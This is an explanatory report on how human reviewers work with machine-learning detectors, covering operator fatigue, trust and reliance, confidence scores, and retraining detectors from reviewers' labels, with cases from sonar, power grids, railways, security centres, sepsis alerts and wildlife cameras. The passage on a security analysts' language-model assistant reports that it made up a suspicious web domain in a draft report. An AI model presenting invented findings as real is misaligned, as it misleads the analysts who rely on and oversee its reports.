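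The operators found about 79 per cent of the main targets when rested and 78 per cent in the final session. They accepted false circles no more often when tired, and finished in 73 minutes instead of 103. But their confidence became a less reliable indication of whether they were right. Given one correct report and one false one, a rested operator was more confident in the correct one about 75 per cent of the time (chance would be 50 per cent). By the final session this had dropped to 70 per cent, because the operators had become more confident in their false reports.

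Performance probably stayed steady for reasons other than the detector. Rested operators found 79 per cent of the targets with or without it, and the study didn't test tired operators without it. In an earlier study by the same group, operators who had no detector also kept up their performance through a night without sleep. The researchers think expertise and practice are the more likely explanation.

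These trained operators accepted about 27 per cent of the false circles and 78 per cent of the true ones, even when rested. At those rates, a reviewer in the running example would send the police 70 true alerts and about 270 false ones a day, a precision of 21 per cent. A gun on a corridor camera may be easier to judge than a shape on a sonar image, but the result gives reason to doubt that trained reviewers will confirm only 5 per cent of false alerts.

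A tired reviewer may sound surer of a false alert than a rested one would, which matters if she tells responders how sure she is. Seeing the machine's output can also change the confidence she reports. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents changed their confidence in a reading after seeing AI output, but not the reading itself. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When a dispatcher hears that both the software and the reviewer are confident, the reviewer's confidence may therefore just reflect the software's.

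Smith and colleagues suggest showing operators how confident the detector is in each circle, but they haven't tested whether this helps tired people. They also haven't tested shorter shifts, such as the four-hour limit at Humans in the Loop. An organisation with night reviewers could record how confident they are in each verdict, then compare how well that confidence predicts their errors on seeded test alerts at the start and end of a shift.

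## What shapes operators' trust and their view of the tool's usefulness

An operator can do better with a tool that he neither trusts nor wants. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) asked an expert to resolve seven simulated power grid emergencies with and without ACAT, a machine learning tool that recommends actions. In one emergency, the loss of a major transmission line, his solution with ACAT scored about 13 per cent better on a measure of how much his actions disturbed the grid. Practice can't explain the better score, because he faced that emergency with ACAT first and without it a day later. But he took one and a half times as long with ACAT, and he trusted it much less than the written procedures.

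He complained that ACAT identified equipment by number, while operators know it by name, and that it was too quick to recommend cutting off customers' power. He said that interpreting the recommendations took longer than solving the problem without them, and he often ignored them. He had some reason to, since his solutions disturbed the grid more with ACAT than without it in four of the seven emergencies. One participant can't show how common this reaction is, but his case shows why researchers need to measure trust, reliance and perceived usefulness separately.

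### Three things to measure

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually ask people about it. Wenskovitch and colleagues adapted a questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, in which people rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with a set of statements. Some statements are about whether the tool seems reliable, competent and understandable. Others are about whether people have faith that it will cope with untested situations, and whether they feel personal attachment to it, meaning they prefer working with it. In five of the seven emergencies, the expert's average rating was about 2 for ACAT and a little over 3 for the procedures. Such ratings measure how reliable a tool seems to the operator, which may differ from how reliable it is.

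Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can observe it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, list several signs of it, such as how often people agree with a tool, how quickly they decide and how closely they supervise it, but each can mislead. A reviewer who agrees with a correct gun alert may have seen the gun herself. Agreement with wrong outputs is better evidence, but researchers also need to know what she would have decided alone, because people can make the same errors as a model, as the lung pathologists did. A fast response can mean that she trusts the detector, that the picture was easy or that she was tired. Continued use is informative only if people are free to stop using the tool.

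Perceived usefulness is an operator's belief that a tool helps them do their job. Researchers can ask operators whether the tool saves time or improves their work, and observe whether they use it when it is optional. According to the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, people intend to use a technology when they believe it is useful and easy to use, and a tool seems more useful when it is easier to use. ACAT's equipment numbers made it harder to use, and therefore less useful to someone in a hurry. The model explains why people adopt a tool, but not whether they rely on it at the right moments.

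### How much trust is right

Suppose a smoke detector raises 100 alerts on clear days and 100 in fog. Eighty of the clear-day alerts are real fires, but only 10 of the fog alerts are. The lookout can send a crew at once or first phone someone near the ridge. The call takes ten minutes and always establishes whether there is a fire.

| Lookout | Fires reached without delay | Fires reached ten minutes late | Wasted trips |
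|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts every alert | 90 | 0 | 110 |
| Trusts no alert | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Trusts only clear-day alerts | 80 | 10 | 20 |

The third lookout's trust is *calibrated*, meaning it matches how reliable the detector is in each condition. A lookout who knew only that 45 per cent of alerts were real over the whole season would be too suspicious on every clear day and too trusting on every foggy one.

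A training course that raised everyone's trust would help the second lookout but might lead the third to waste up to 90 more trips, so higher trust is not in itself a good result. Researchers use *misuse* to mean relying on a tool when that reliance isn't justified, and *disuse* to mean rejecting a tool when it could have helped.

Wenskovitch and colleagues follow Hoff and Bashir, who divide trust into three layers. *Dispositional* trust is the lookout's general tendency to trust machines. *Situational* trust depends on circumstances such as fog or a heavy workload. *Learned* trust comes from what the lookout knows about this detector, mostly from working with it.

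A reviewer's learned trust will depend mainly on precision, because she sees only the alerts. In the running example of gun detection, most alerts are false, so she should have little trust in any one of them. She can still find the detector very useful, because it saves her from checking a million clips a day.

### Signallers who left the automation alone

Much of the research on trust in automation comes from laboratories, but Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched 21 experienced signallers at work in four British railway control centres. Their software, Automated Route Setting, sets train routes and decides which late train goes first. The signallers supervise it on the loop, stepping in only to overrule it, though it isn't a machine learning detector and raises no alerts. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict a bad choice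 to prevent it.

A researcher noted what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes, then gave the signaller a 19-statement questionnaire. Signallers spent between 1 and 19 per cent of the time intervening, and this varied a lot even between people handling almost identical traffic at the same workstation. The study compared the eight who intervened least, relative to colleagues at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most.

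Those who intervened little agreed more strongly that they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions. They were also less likely to call it unpredictable and reported more trust overall. The two groups differed on only one of six statements about the software's reliability and competence.

The sample was small, and with 19 statements and three kinds of activity, the researchers made 57 comparisons. About three of these would probably have shown a difference by chance. They found nine differences, seven of them about intervention, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but it could explain any single one. One signaller intervened far more in one session than in another at the same workstation, although everything was running smoothly both times.

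The direction of cause is also unclear. Understanding the software may lead signallers to leave it alone, or those who leave it alone may notice fewer surprises and so feel that they understand it. The questionnaire recorded how well signallers believed they understood the software, but nobody tested whether they did. The study also did not measure whether the interventions were good ones, and a signaller who often steps in may be preventing delays.

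Laboratory experiments usually find that reliability matters most. One likely reason the signaller study differs is that experimenters can vary an aid's reliability and observe how trust changes, whereas the signallers all supervised the same mature system and agreed that it performed well in normal conditions. A view they all share can't explain why some intervene more than others. The study doesn't show that reliability is unimportant, and a system that set wrong routes every day would probably lose every signaller's trust.

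Balfe and colleagues give other reasons. Laboratory participants have little time to learn how a system behaves, and their mistakes have no real consequences. These participants can often only switch the aid on or off, whereas a signaller can overrule a single decision. The signallers had also worked with the software for at least five years.

The signallers' average trust in the tool was only neutral. Most considered it less competent than themselves, and they strongly disagreed that it handled disruption well. Yet a signaller chose to work without it in only one of the 24 sessions. They seem to have found it useful because it did most of the routine work, and they seem to have known when it needed watching.

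An operator's disposition may also affect trust. Balfe and colleagues cite research in which the people most inclined to trust automation lost the most trust when it failed. If an organisation picks its keenest staff to try out a detector, their enthusiasm may therefore fade quickly after the first bad false alarms.

### An assistant for security analysts

In a security operations centre, software raises alerts about possible intrusions into an organisation's computer networks, and analysts decide whether each alert is an attack or harmless. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant for the centre at a large university. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during the 14-month study.

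The assistant, called the Companion, is a language model that checks a suspicious address against outside databases, searches the network logs, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read the centre's systems but can't change anything in them. The analyst edits the report and closes the case, or "ticket". Analysts can also ask the Companion questions and rewrite its standing instructions.

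Analysts could choose whether to use the Companion, and in the first month they used it on only three of the tickets that the researchers later studied. It described its search results in text, and although the text was correct, one analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. Analysts attached screenshots of such searches to their own reports, so in late May 2026 the researchers had the Companion do the same. By the end of July, analysts had used it on another 105 tickets. In the last four weeks of the record, they used it for 48 per cent of all the centre's tickets.

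The researchers believe the screenshots made the difference because they let an analyst check a result at a glance. A language model can invent a search result in its text, but this model couldn't produce images, so a screenshot had to come from the real web page. One analyst said that to trust the Companion more, they would need to "see the pathway" to its conclusion. The evidence that the screenshots helped is suggestive at best, since there were only three tickets to compare with and analysts were getting used to the tool over the same months.

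Analysts also kept more of the Companion's text when it followed their own instructions. The median similarity between draft and final report was 98 per cent for these drafts, compared with 70 per cent for drafts written under the original instructions. But analysts who wrote their own instructions may have liked the Companion more to begin with.

Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Analyst's estimate without it |
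|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | about 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

The analysts clearly thought the Companion was useful, but how much time it saved them is less certain. Banstola and colleagues conclude that it saved these analysts 30 to 50 per cent of their time, a figure that depends on the analysts' own estimates because nobody timed their work without it. The measured times include interruptions, which would make the true saving larger, but the analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion and may have picked the easier ones. A5 reported saving ten minutes a ticket, but if most of A5's tickets were routine, the Companion made the work slower.

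### Usefulness or over-reliance?

Near the end of the study, A2 told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This would be worrying if A2 had stopped checking the Companion's conclusions or could no longer do the job without it. Routine use alone is not a concern, since an accountant might say the same about a spreadsheet.

The researchers found some reassuring signs that analysts did not accept everything the Companion wrote. Analysts kept at least part of its text in 91 per cent of tickets, but agreed with its verdict in only 67 per cent. In 34 tickets, they deleted the action it recommended. One analyst asked where a suspicious web domain in a draft had come from and discovered that the Companion had made it up.

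The pattern looks less reassuring when the tickets are sorted by verdict. The paper's counts imply the following:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst: harmless | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to a less serious rating. They often had good reason. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that they closed as harmless involved the same kind of network tunnel, which students at the university often set up. The analysts knew how common these tunnels were, information the Companion did not have.

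But all 38 times the Companion called an alert harmless, the analyst agreed. Those verdicts may well have been correct, since most alerts in such centres are harmless. Over-reliance would do the most damage in these cases, though. If the Companion wrongly clears an intrusion and the analyst agrees, the result is a reviewer miss, and probably nobody looks at the alert again. The analysts' willingness to reject alarming verdicts doesn't show how carefully they checked these 38.

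Screenshots help less with this kind of error because they prove that a search returned a certain result, but not that the Companion ran all the searches it should have. In 12 tickets, analysts had to add evidence that the Companion's tools had failed to find.

Banstola and colleagues suggest that independent analysts could redo some of the tickets. If those analysts worked without seeing the Companion's drafts and found intrusions among the 38 tickets, its users would have been relying on it too much. If they found none and took longer, that would be evidence that the Companion is useful, though 38 tickets are too few to rule out a rare miss. Another test would compare analysts' errors on ordinary days with those made when the Companion is offline. Three analysts asked during maintenance when it would be back, which shows that they missed it but not whether their work suffered.

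The centre gave access only to experienced analysts, who had already learned to investigate alerts by hand. New staff who learn the job with the Companion might find it harder to notice what it has left out. The analysts also knew they were using an experimental tool at their own risk. The researchers acknowledge that people may treat it differently once management has approved it.

### Why clinicians answered a sepsis alert

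Sepsis is a whole-body reaction, usually to an infection, that damages the organs and can kill. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, looks for signs of it in hospital records. Over two years at five hospitals, it raised 31,591 alerts. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89 per cent of these alerts, and of 73 per cent within three hours. They write that with most such systems, users respond to between 6 and 45 per cent of alerts, or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them.

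Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38 per cent of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. They seem to have considered the alerts worth answering even though most were wrong.

To find out why, Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had. This didn't bother them much. They had seen how TREWS behaved with different patients, and colleagues or department heads had recommended it. They could also question the development team and have the alerts adjusted to suit their patients.

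Clinicians could also check the alerts. At their request, the developers set TREWS to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, so that a doctor who went to the bedside would find evidence of a problem. An earlier alert might allow earlier treatment, but a doctor who sees nothing wrong with the patient may dismiss it and trust the next one less.

Besides using TREWS for diagnosis, clinicians found that it helped them decide which patient to see next and reminded them of treatments that were due. The old alert had kept prompting doctors to order a test even after they had ruled out sepsis, which one doctor called "irritating".

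These interviews are compatible with the study of signallers, in which understanding mattered a great deal. The signallers needed to predict what their software would do next, which doesn't require knowing how it calculates. The clinicians learned to make similar predictions by watching TREWS, and could examine the patient when they were in doubt. The security analysts could check screenshots. In each case, operators wanted a way to tell when the machine was wrong. How much operators need to understand isn't settled, however, and Schwartz (2022) calls for more research on which explanations make hospital prediction tools easier to understand.

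Some clinicians worried that colleagues would rely on the tool instead of their own judgment, and one said they had seen this happen. The interviews come from a single hospital where the system was unusually well liked. Some of the researchers had developed the system, and at least one author has ties to Bayesian Health, a company that sells AI to hospitals.

Larger studies have since looked at what happened to patients. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) linked use of the tool to treatment 1.85 hours earlier. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study by Adams and colleagues of more than 590,000 hospital visits. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they left the alert unaddressed. But quick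 responses weren't randomly assigned. An overstretched ward may be slow both to answer alerts and to treat patients, so some of the difference could have arisen without TREWS.

The Epic Sepsis Model, the main rival to TREWS, has done much worse. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of its alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. In an outside test, the model detected a third of sepsis cases with a precision of 12 per cent. At that precision, clinicians would have to answer about eight alerts to find one real case, compared with fewer than three for TREWS. However, the figures come from different hospitals, and the TREWS figure depends on the clinicians' own verdicts.

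The Epic model's alerts also tended to give doctors information they already had. The model reportedly identified 87 per cent of high-risk patients overall, but only 53 per cent when limited to data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Its predictions relied partly on signs that a doctor was already worried, so even a correct alert could be useless because the doctor had already ordered the test.

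*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes TREWS's better results in large part to the clinicians who helped design it. That is plausible, but the article acknowledges that the two systems also differed in their training data, what they were designed to predict, and how much support hospitals gave them.

### Do confidence scores help?

Confidence scores are meant to show operators when a machine is likely to be wrong. In a 2021 experiment by Ingram and colleagues, showing people these scores did not increase their trust in an image classifier. Their trust depended mostly on the classifier's accuracy. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, suspected that the scores had been poor. Ingram and colleagues had used the probability that the classifier assigned to its own answer, and classifiers often assign high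 probabilities to wrong answers. Warmsley and colleagues instead trained a second network to estimate whether the classifier's answer was correct.

They tested this with 16 staff at their own company's laboratory, in two rounds of eight. Each person worked with two classifiers, both 80 per cent accurate, on 50 pictures of things like cats and ships. One classifier used the ordinary probability as its score and the other used the second network. Before each answer, the classifier either asked for help or said that it needed none, depending largely on its score. The person had five seconds to decide whether to take over. The first round had these results:

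| | Ordinary score | Improved score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors left uncorrected, out of 50 pictures | 4.75 | about 2.4 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | about 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Trust was 34 per cent higher with the improved score in the first round and 52 per cent higher in the second. The reported overall gains were about 40 per cent in trust and 5 per cent in team performance.

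People took over less often when the classifier was right and more often when it was wrong. This fall in both kinds of mistake is better evidence of calibrated trust than the rise in trust itself. Because both classifiers were equally accurate, measuring trust alone would not have shown whether the increase was deserved.

The experiment compared a good confidence score with a poor one, so it can't show whether either is better than no score. It also shows little about the effect of displaying a number, because participants saw the score only after they had decided whether to take over, too late for it to help with that picture. The gain probably came mainly from better-timed requests for help. The participants were also engineers and scientists with experience of AI, and they could recognise a cat without help. A reviewer who is warned that the detector is unsure about a blurred object may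 be no better at identifying it.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, claim much larger benefits for security analysts. Their proposed screen shows a corrected probability that the alert is an attack, a label for how uncertain this is, and a recommendation that takes into account the costs of both kinds of error. They planned to test it with 40 people but postponed the study for lack of resources and ethics approval, although parts of the paper read as if recruitment had already happened. The results come from simulated analysts who always follow a fixed rule. For one of the two detectors, they were:

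| Simulated screen | Analyst escalates at a probability of | Attacks closed as harmless | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Uncorrected score | 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Proposed screen | about 0.09 | 77 | 18,007 |

The large fall in missed attacks comes with a much lower threshold for escalating alerts. Chowdhury and Tanvir treat a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the standard rule, F / (F + M), gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09. A simulated analyst who escalates at that level will miss fewer attacks than one who waits for 0.5 or 0.7. An organisation could get the same result by applying the corrected probabilities and threshold automatically, without showing anyone a score. The analyst is also meant to escalate alerts labelled uncertain, but the label has no effect here because those alerts have probabilities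 between 0.45 and 0.55, already far above the threshold.

The paper also assumes that people who see an uncorrected score will require a probability of 0.7 before they escalate. This is a guess that the study could have tested with its 40 participants. The simulation supports choosing a threshold that reflects the consequences of errors, but it provides no evidence about how a confidence score affects an analyst's trust or decisions.

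Operators may also be able to learn when a machine is likely to be wrong. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) had experts study the decisions of an algorithm that looks for faulty generators on the power grid and is right 85 per cent of the time. The experts learned that many of its errors involved complex disturbances. According to PNNL's press release *Want Better AI?* (2023), after a few hours they could predict when the algorithm would be right better than its own confidence score did. The test covered only one algorithm and 124 events, but the method would be easy to try elsewhere. A school district, for example, could show new reviewers a few hundred past alerts with the correct answers, so that they learn which umbrellas and instruments the detector mistakes for guns.

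## How reviewers' verdicts are used to improve the detector

Developers can also train the detector on the past alerts that show new reviewers which umbrellas look like guns. Each verdict labels a clip, giving the machine learning model the labeled examples it needs for training. If enough clips of umbrellas are labeled "no gun", a retrained detector should give umbrellas lower scores.

### From a click to a new model

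A reviewer's rejection doesn't change the detector until the model is retrained. Roboflow's *Human-in-the-Loop Computer Vision* (2026), a post by a company that sells vision software, describes the usual process with an example from battery inspection. An operator marks a detection as right or wrong, and the software stores the answer with the picture, the model's prediction, the production line and the type of defect. Later, the team that maintains the model adds the detections marked as wrong to the data for the next training run.

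Before training, the team should remove duplicates and check doubtful verdicts. After training, the team should test the new model on pictures kept out of the training set and release it only if it performs better than the old one. In regulated factories, a correction can take weeks to months, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), partly because the engineers who see the errors every day can't retrain the model themselves.

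The test is easy to get wrong because a detector can pass it by recognising a fire it was trained on. For example, a camera on a ridge may take 30 nearly identical pictures of one fire, of which 25 go into the training set and 5 into the test set. *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection* (Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of smoke pictures built for PyroNear, a wildfire detection project, in which all the pictures of any one fire are in the same set.

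*Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks for methane leaks in satellite images for the UN Environment Programme, whose analysts check what it finds. The team split the images by date. For the main satellite instrument, they kept those from 2024 for choosing and testing models. The number of training tiles with leaks has since grown from 2,796 to 5,743, but the test months have stayed the same so that the team can compare old and new models.

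The test also needs to use the same mix of material that the detector processes in deployment. On small tiles, about half of which showed leaks, 73 per cent of the pixels that the methane model marked were correct. On 200 full satellite images, the same kind of model found an average of 213 out of 311 leaks but raised about 3,600 false alarms.

Some systems retrain automatically. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes security software that checks its accuracy every day against all the labels analysts have stored. If accuracy falls below 90 per cent, the software trains new models on those labels and deploys them. Because the check and the training use the same labels, a model could pass the check by memorising them.

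### Fixes that need no retraining

Suppose a smoke camera overlooks a factory, and steam from a vent sets off 20 false alerts a day. Someone could mask the vent by setting the software to ignore that patch of the picture. This takes a minute and stops all 20 alerts, but a fire behind the vent will then raise no alert until its smoke drifts out of the patch. Retraining the detector on pictures of steam might stop these false alerts on every camera, but it could also make the detector worse at spotting thin white smoke everywhere.

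An organisation can also set a separate threshold for each camera, such as a higher one for a camera overlooking a valley that often fills with fog. Růžička and colleagues suggest different thresholds near known sources of methane. A lower threshold would make sense there, because leaks are more common. They chose not to give the location itself to the model, because the model might memorise where earlier leaks were and do badly in new areas.

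Changing the threshold can even change what a detector is useful for. In *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers*, Dertien, Negi and colleagues (2023) tested cameras in India that recognise tigers and send the pictures to forest officials. When they set the threshold very low, the tiger detector also reported leopards and sloth bears.

Other fixes require some training but no new labels. The methane team trained the same model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. On the 200 full images, this cut false alarms from about 3,600 to 1,500, while the number of leaks found fell from an average of 213 for a single model to 207.

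*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection* describes a factory detector that relies on stored knowledge about the product. When an engineer labels a flagged item "normal" or "defect", the software edits that knowledge, and the change takes effect immediately. In one example, a short review session cleared a false alarm on pictures that nobody had reviewed, while real defects still raised alerts. However, a mistaken "normal" label would also take effect immediately.

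### Why alerts teach little about misses

Retraining can do harm that doesn't show up in the verdicts. In the running example with the lower threshold, reviewers see 90 guns and 1,000 harmless objects a day. Their verdicts give the detector 1,000 examples of what not to flag, but none of the ten guns it missed. Suppose retraining has the same effect as the stricter threshold did. Precision would rise from 8 to 29 per cent, but the detector would miss 20 guns a day instead of 10, and none of those 20 would be labelled.

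This is the selective labels problem. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that settles whether they are ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces that work back to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

Testing on past alerts helps only a little. The old detector flagged every gun in that test set, so its measured sensitivity is 100 per cent, although it actually found only 90 of 100 guns. If the new detector finds 80 of those 90, it scores 89 per cent, and a careful team will notice the drop. But if the team builds its next test set from the new detector's alerts, the new detector will also score 100 per cent.

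Researchers who monitored gibbons in Malaysia and Cambodia faced this limit. They checked all 3,046 detections from one Malaysian forest and found that 285 were false, a precision of about 90 per cent. But *Automated Detection of Gibbon Calls From Passive Acoustic Monitoring Data* reports that they couldn't effectively estimate what share of all calls the detector had found.

When researchers know about every event, they can see the trade-off between false alarms and missed events. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) compares two versions of a model that recognises animals in African forests, including those that raid crops at the edge of a park. The new version eliminated all 11 of the old version's false alarms but missed two more events. The improvement came from adding categories for domestic animals rather than from reviewers' labels, but retraining on rejected alerts could also make a model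 miss more events.

A detector can become more precise without missing more cases. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a five-month trial in which a new model ran on live data alongside an older set of rules. Investigators found that 13.3 per cent of the model's alerts were true, compared with 3.7 per cent for the rules, and the model raised 58 per cent fewer alerts. For every 100 alerts from the rules, the model raised about 42. If the reviewed alerts were typical, between five and six of those 42 were true, compared with just under four of the 100. The model therefore seems to have found more true cases than the rules did, though the comparison doesn't cover cases that neither system flagged.

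### Looking for the misses

Labeling a random sample of the clips that raised no alert is a slow way to find the guns the detector missed. In the running example, there are about 999,000 of these clips a day, and ten show guns. A sample of 10,000 would take 83 hours to review and contain an average of 0.1 clips showing guns, so finding each miss would take more than 800 hours on average.

Clips that scored just below the threshold are a much better place to look for missed guns. At the stricter threshold, the detector misses 20 guns a day, and ten of these are among the 810 clips that only the lower threshold would flag. A reviewer who labels a random tenth of those clips will find about one missed gun in 40 minutes. The other ten guns scored too low for this group, and they may be the most useful for training the detector.

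Lostanlen and colleagues collected every daylight picture that scored above 0.2 for smoke. They also saved pictures from the same camera for 15 minutes before and after each detection. The earlier pictures may show the same fire when its smoke was still too faint for the detector, so a detection at 2:20 could help label smoke the detector missed at 2:10.

People can also search for misses themselves, which works well when the amount of material is manageable. During 11 months of operation, the methane detector found 2,851 leaks that analysts confirmed. The analysts found another 1,076 that it had missed, which puts its sensitivity at about 73 per cent, or lower if the analysts also missed some. It found 79 per cent of the known leaks from oil and gas but only 63 per cent of those from coal. Coal leaks are underrepresented in the original training data, and many are in mountains, where the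 plumes have different shapes. The team therefore knows which examples to add, which it could not have learned from the alerts alone.

An organisation can also learn of misses from outside reports, such as a phone call about a fire or a teacher finding a weapon in a locker. It can then find the recording from that time and place and label it. Card fraud often takes longer to discover. According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), one real system blocked only 1 per cent of fraudulent cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30 per cent within a day. Most took up to a week or ten days.

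Late labels are less of a problem than selective ones. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that if the delay depends on neither the model nor the true answer, measured performance is only out of date. Bias arises when the model's decision or the true answer affects which labels arrive. Outside reports are biased in this way because someone has to notice the event. A fire near a road will probably prompt a call, but a gun that a student carries in a bag all day and takes home may never be discovered. Staff searches are also biased, and *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) warns that each fraud investigator's searches favour different cases.

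To correct for uneven sampling, the team can weight each label by one divided by the clip's chance of being sampled. If reviewers label one in ten of the clips just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the remaining clips, each label counts ten times in the first group and 1,000 times in the second. The weighted totals are right on average but can be far off on any given day. Each day the second group contains ten guns, so on about 99 days in 100 the sample includes none of them and the estimate is zero. On the other day it includes one, and the estimate is 1,000.

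Weighting can't help with clips that have no chance of getting a label, a limit that *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) discusses. If the software deletes every unflagged clip overnight, the team can never learn from them.

### Asking about the doubtful cases

In *active learning*, the software selects which items people should label, often those with the least certain predictions. Labeling a clip that could show either a gun or an umbrella should improve the detector more than labeling another obvious umbrella after hundreds of similar examples.

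If reviewers are sent only the clips the detector is unsure about, they won't label its confident mistakes, such as a gun classified as an umbrella. *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (2022) notes that faulty products can go unlabelled in this way. Some random checks are therefore still useful, especially when the targets change in ways the model hasn't learned.

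Active learning also takes reviewers' time away from their main job. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that raises 100 alerts a day, because investigators can contact only a small number of cardholders. Each answer settles a case and also becomes a training label. Checking the 100 riskiest transactions should catch the most fraud that day, so checking ones the detector is unsure about instead may improve the detector but lets more fraud through at first. About 0.2 per cent of transactions are fraudulent, so ten random checks a day would find one fraud every 50 days on average.

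Carcillo and colleagues describe a compromise that reserves some of the 100 transactions reviewed each day for exploration and fills the rest with the riskiest ones. Whether the exploration helps overall is uncertain. *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) reports a test that used active learning for the first 100 steps and then switched to the riskiest cases. The early losses remained until there was no fraud left to find, and simpler methods that chose the riskiest cases from the start stayed competitive. But the test used a limited pool of past transactions, which may not show the benefit of learning about new kinds of fraud.

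The conflict is easier to manage with gun alerts. A reviewer has to check an alert within seconds, but a training label is just as useful a week later. Reviewers could label doubtful clips during quiet hours, in a separate queue that they leave as soon as an alert arrives. At 30 seconds each, 100 clips would take 50 minutes.

### Before and after at Gorongosa

Published before-and-after figures for detectors in use seem to be rare. Some of the most detailed are in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The paper's model identifies animals in pictures from motion-triggered cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. The system accepts the model's high-confidence answers, and an expert labels the remaining pictures.

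To test this, the researchers divided existing pictures into two batches to represent two periods of data collection. The first had 26 categories, mostly species, and the second had those plus 15 new ones. They trained a model on the first batch and ran it on the second. Its confidence was low for 21.3 per cent of the pictures, so experts labelled those. The researchers then retrained the model on the experts' labels and its own high-confidence predictions, and tested it on pictures they had held back.

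| Labels for the second batch | Share labelled by people | Average accuracy across categories |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers only | 0% | 69.2% |
| Model's confident answers, experts for the rest | 21.3% | 77.2% |
| Experts for everything, conventional training | 100% | 75.8% |

The experts' labels raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. The last row uses a different training method, so it doesn't show that fewer human labels are better. The researchers divided the pictures at random, but in a real second year the weather, vegetation and camera positions might all have changed.

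They then used the model on 623,333 new pictures from the same sites, and it was confident about 78.7 per cent of them. Two experts checked a random sample of 1,000 of these confident answers and agreed with 88.6 per cent. At that rate, about 56,000 confident answers were wrong, and nobody would have looked at any of them without such a check. The researchers explain how to retrain the model on the new pictures, but they give before-and-after figures only from the earlier test.

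The new pictures also included two species the model had not been trained on. It had low confidence on 20 of the 24 pictures of African wild dogs and 4 of the 5 of leopards, so those went to the experts. In the earlier test, it had given high-confidence answers for about a quarter of the training pictures of new species. Those answers had to be wrong because the model had no category for the animals, but the retraining treated them as correct.

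The results for other systems are harder to interpret. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (2026) reports that a satellite detector performed better when retrained after the first feedback from orbit. It scored above 94 per cent on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. But the earlier test used simulated data, and the new test set had only eight images.

### When the labels are wrong

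Even a fairly good reviewer can produce poor labels when the target is rare. The fallible reviewer in the running example confirms 131 clips each day, but 50 of them (38 per cent) show something other than a gun. Many of these clips will show the objects that look most like guns, so training on them would make the detector more confident in its worst mistakes. Her rejections are more reliable, since only 9 of the 959 clips she rejects show guns.

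Some wrong labels come from reviewers answering too quickly. *Analyzing a human-in-the-loop's decisions for the detection of data poisoning* (Carley and Price, 2021) suggests tracking how long reviewers take to answer and how consistent their answers are. If a reviewer rejects a blurred clip in half a second, someone should check the label before it goes into the training set.

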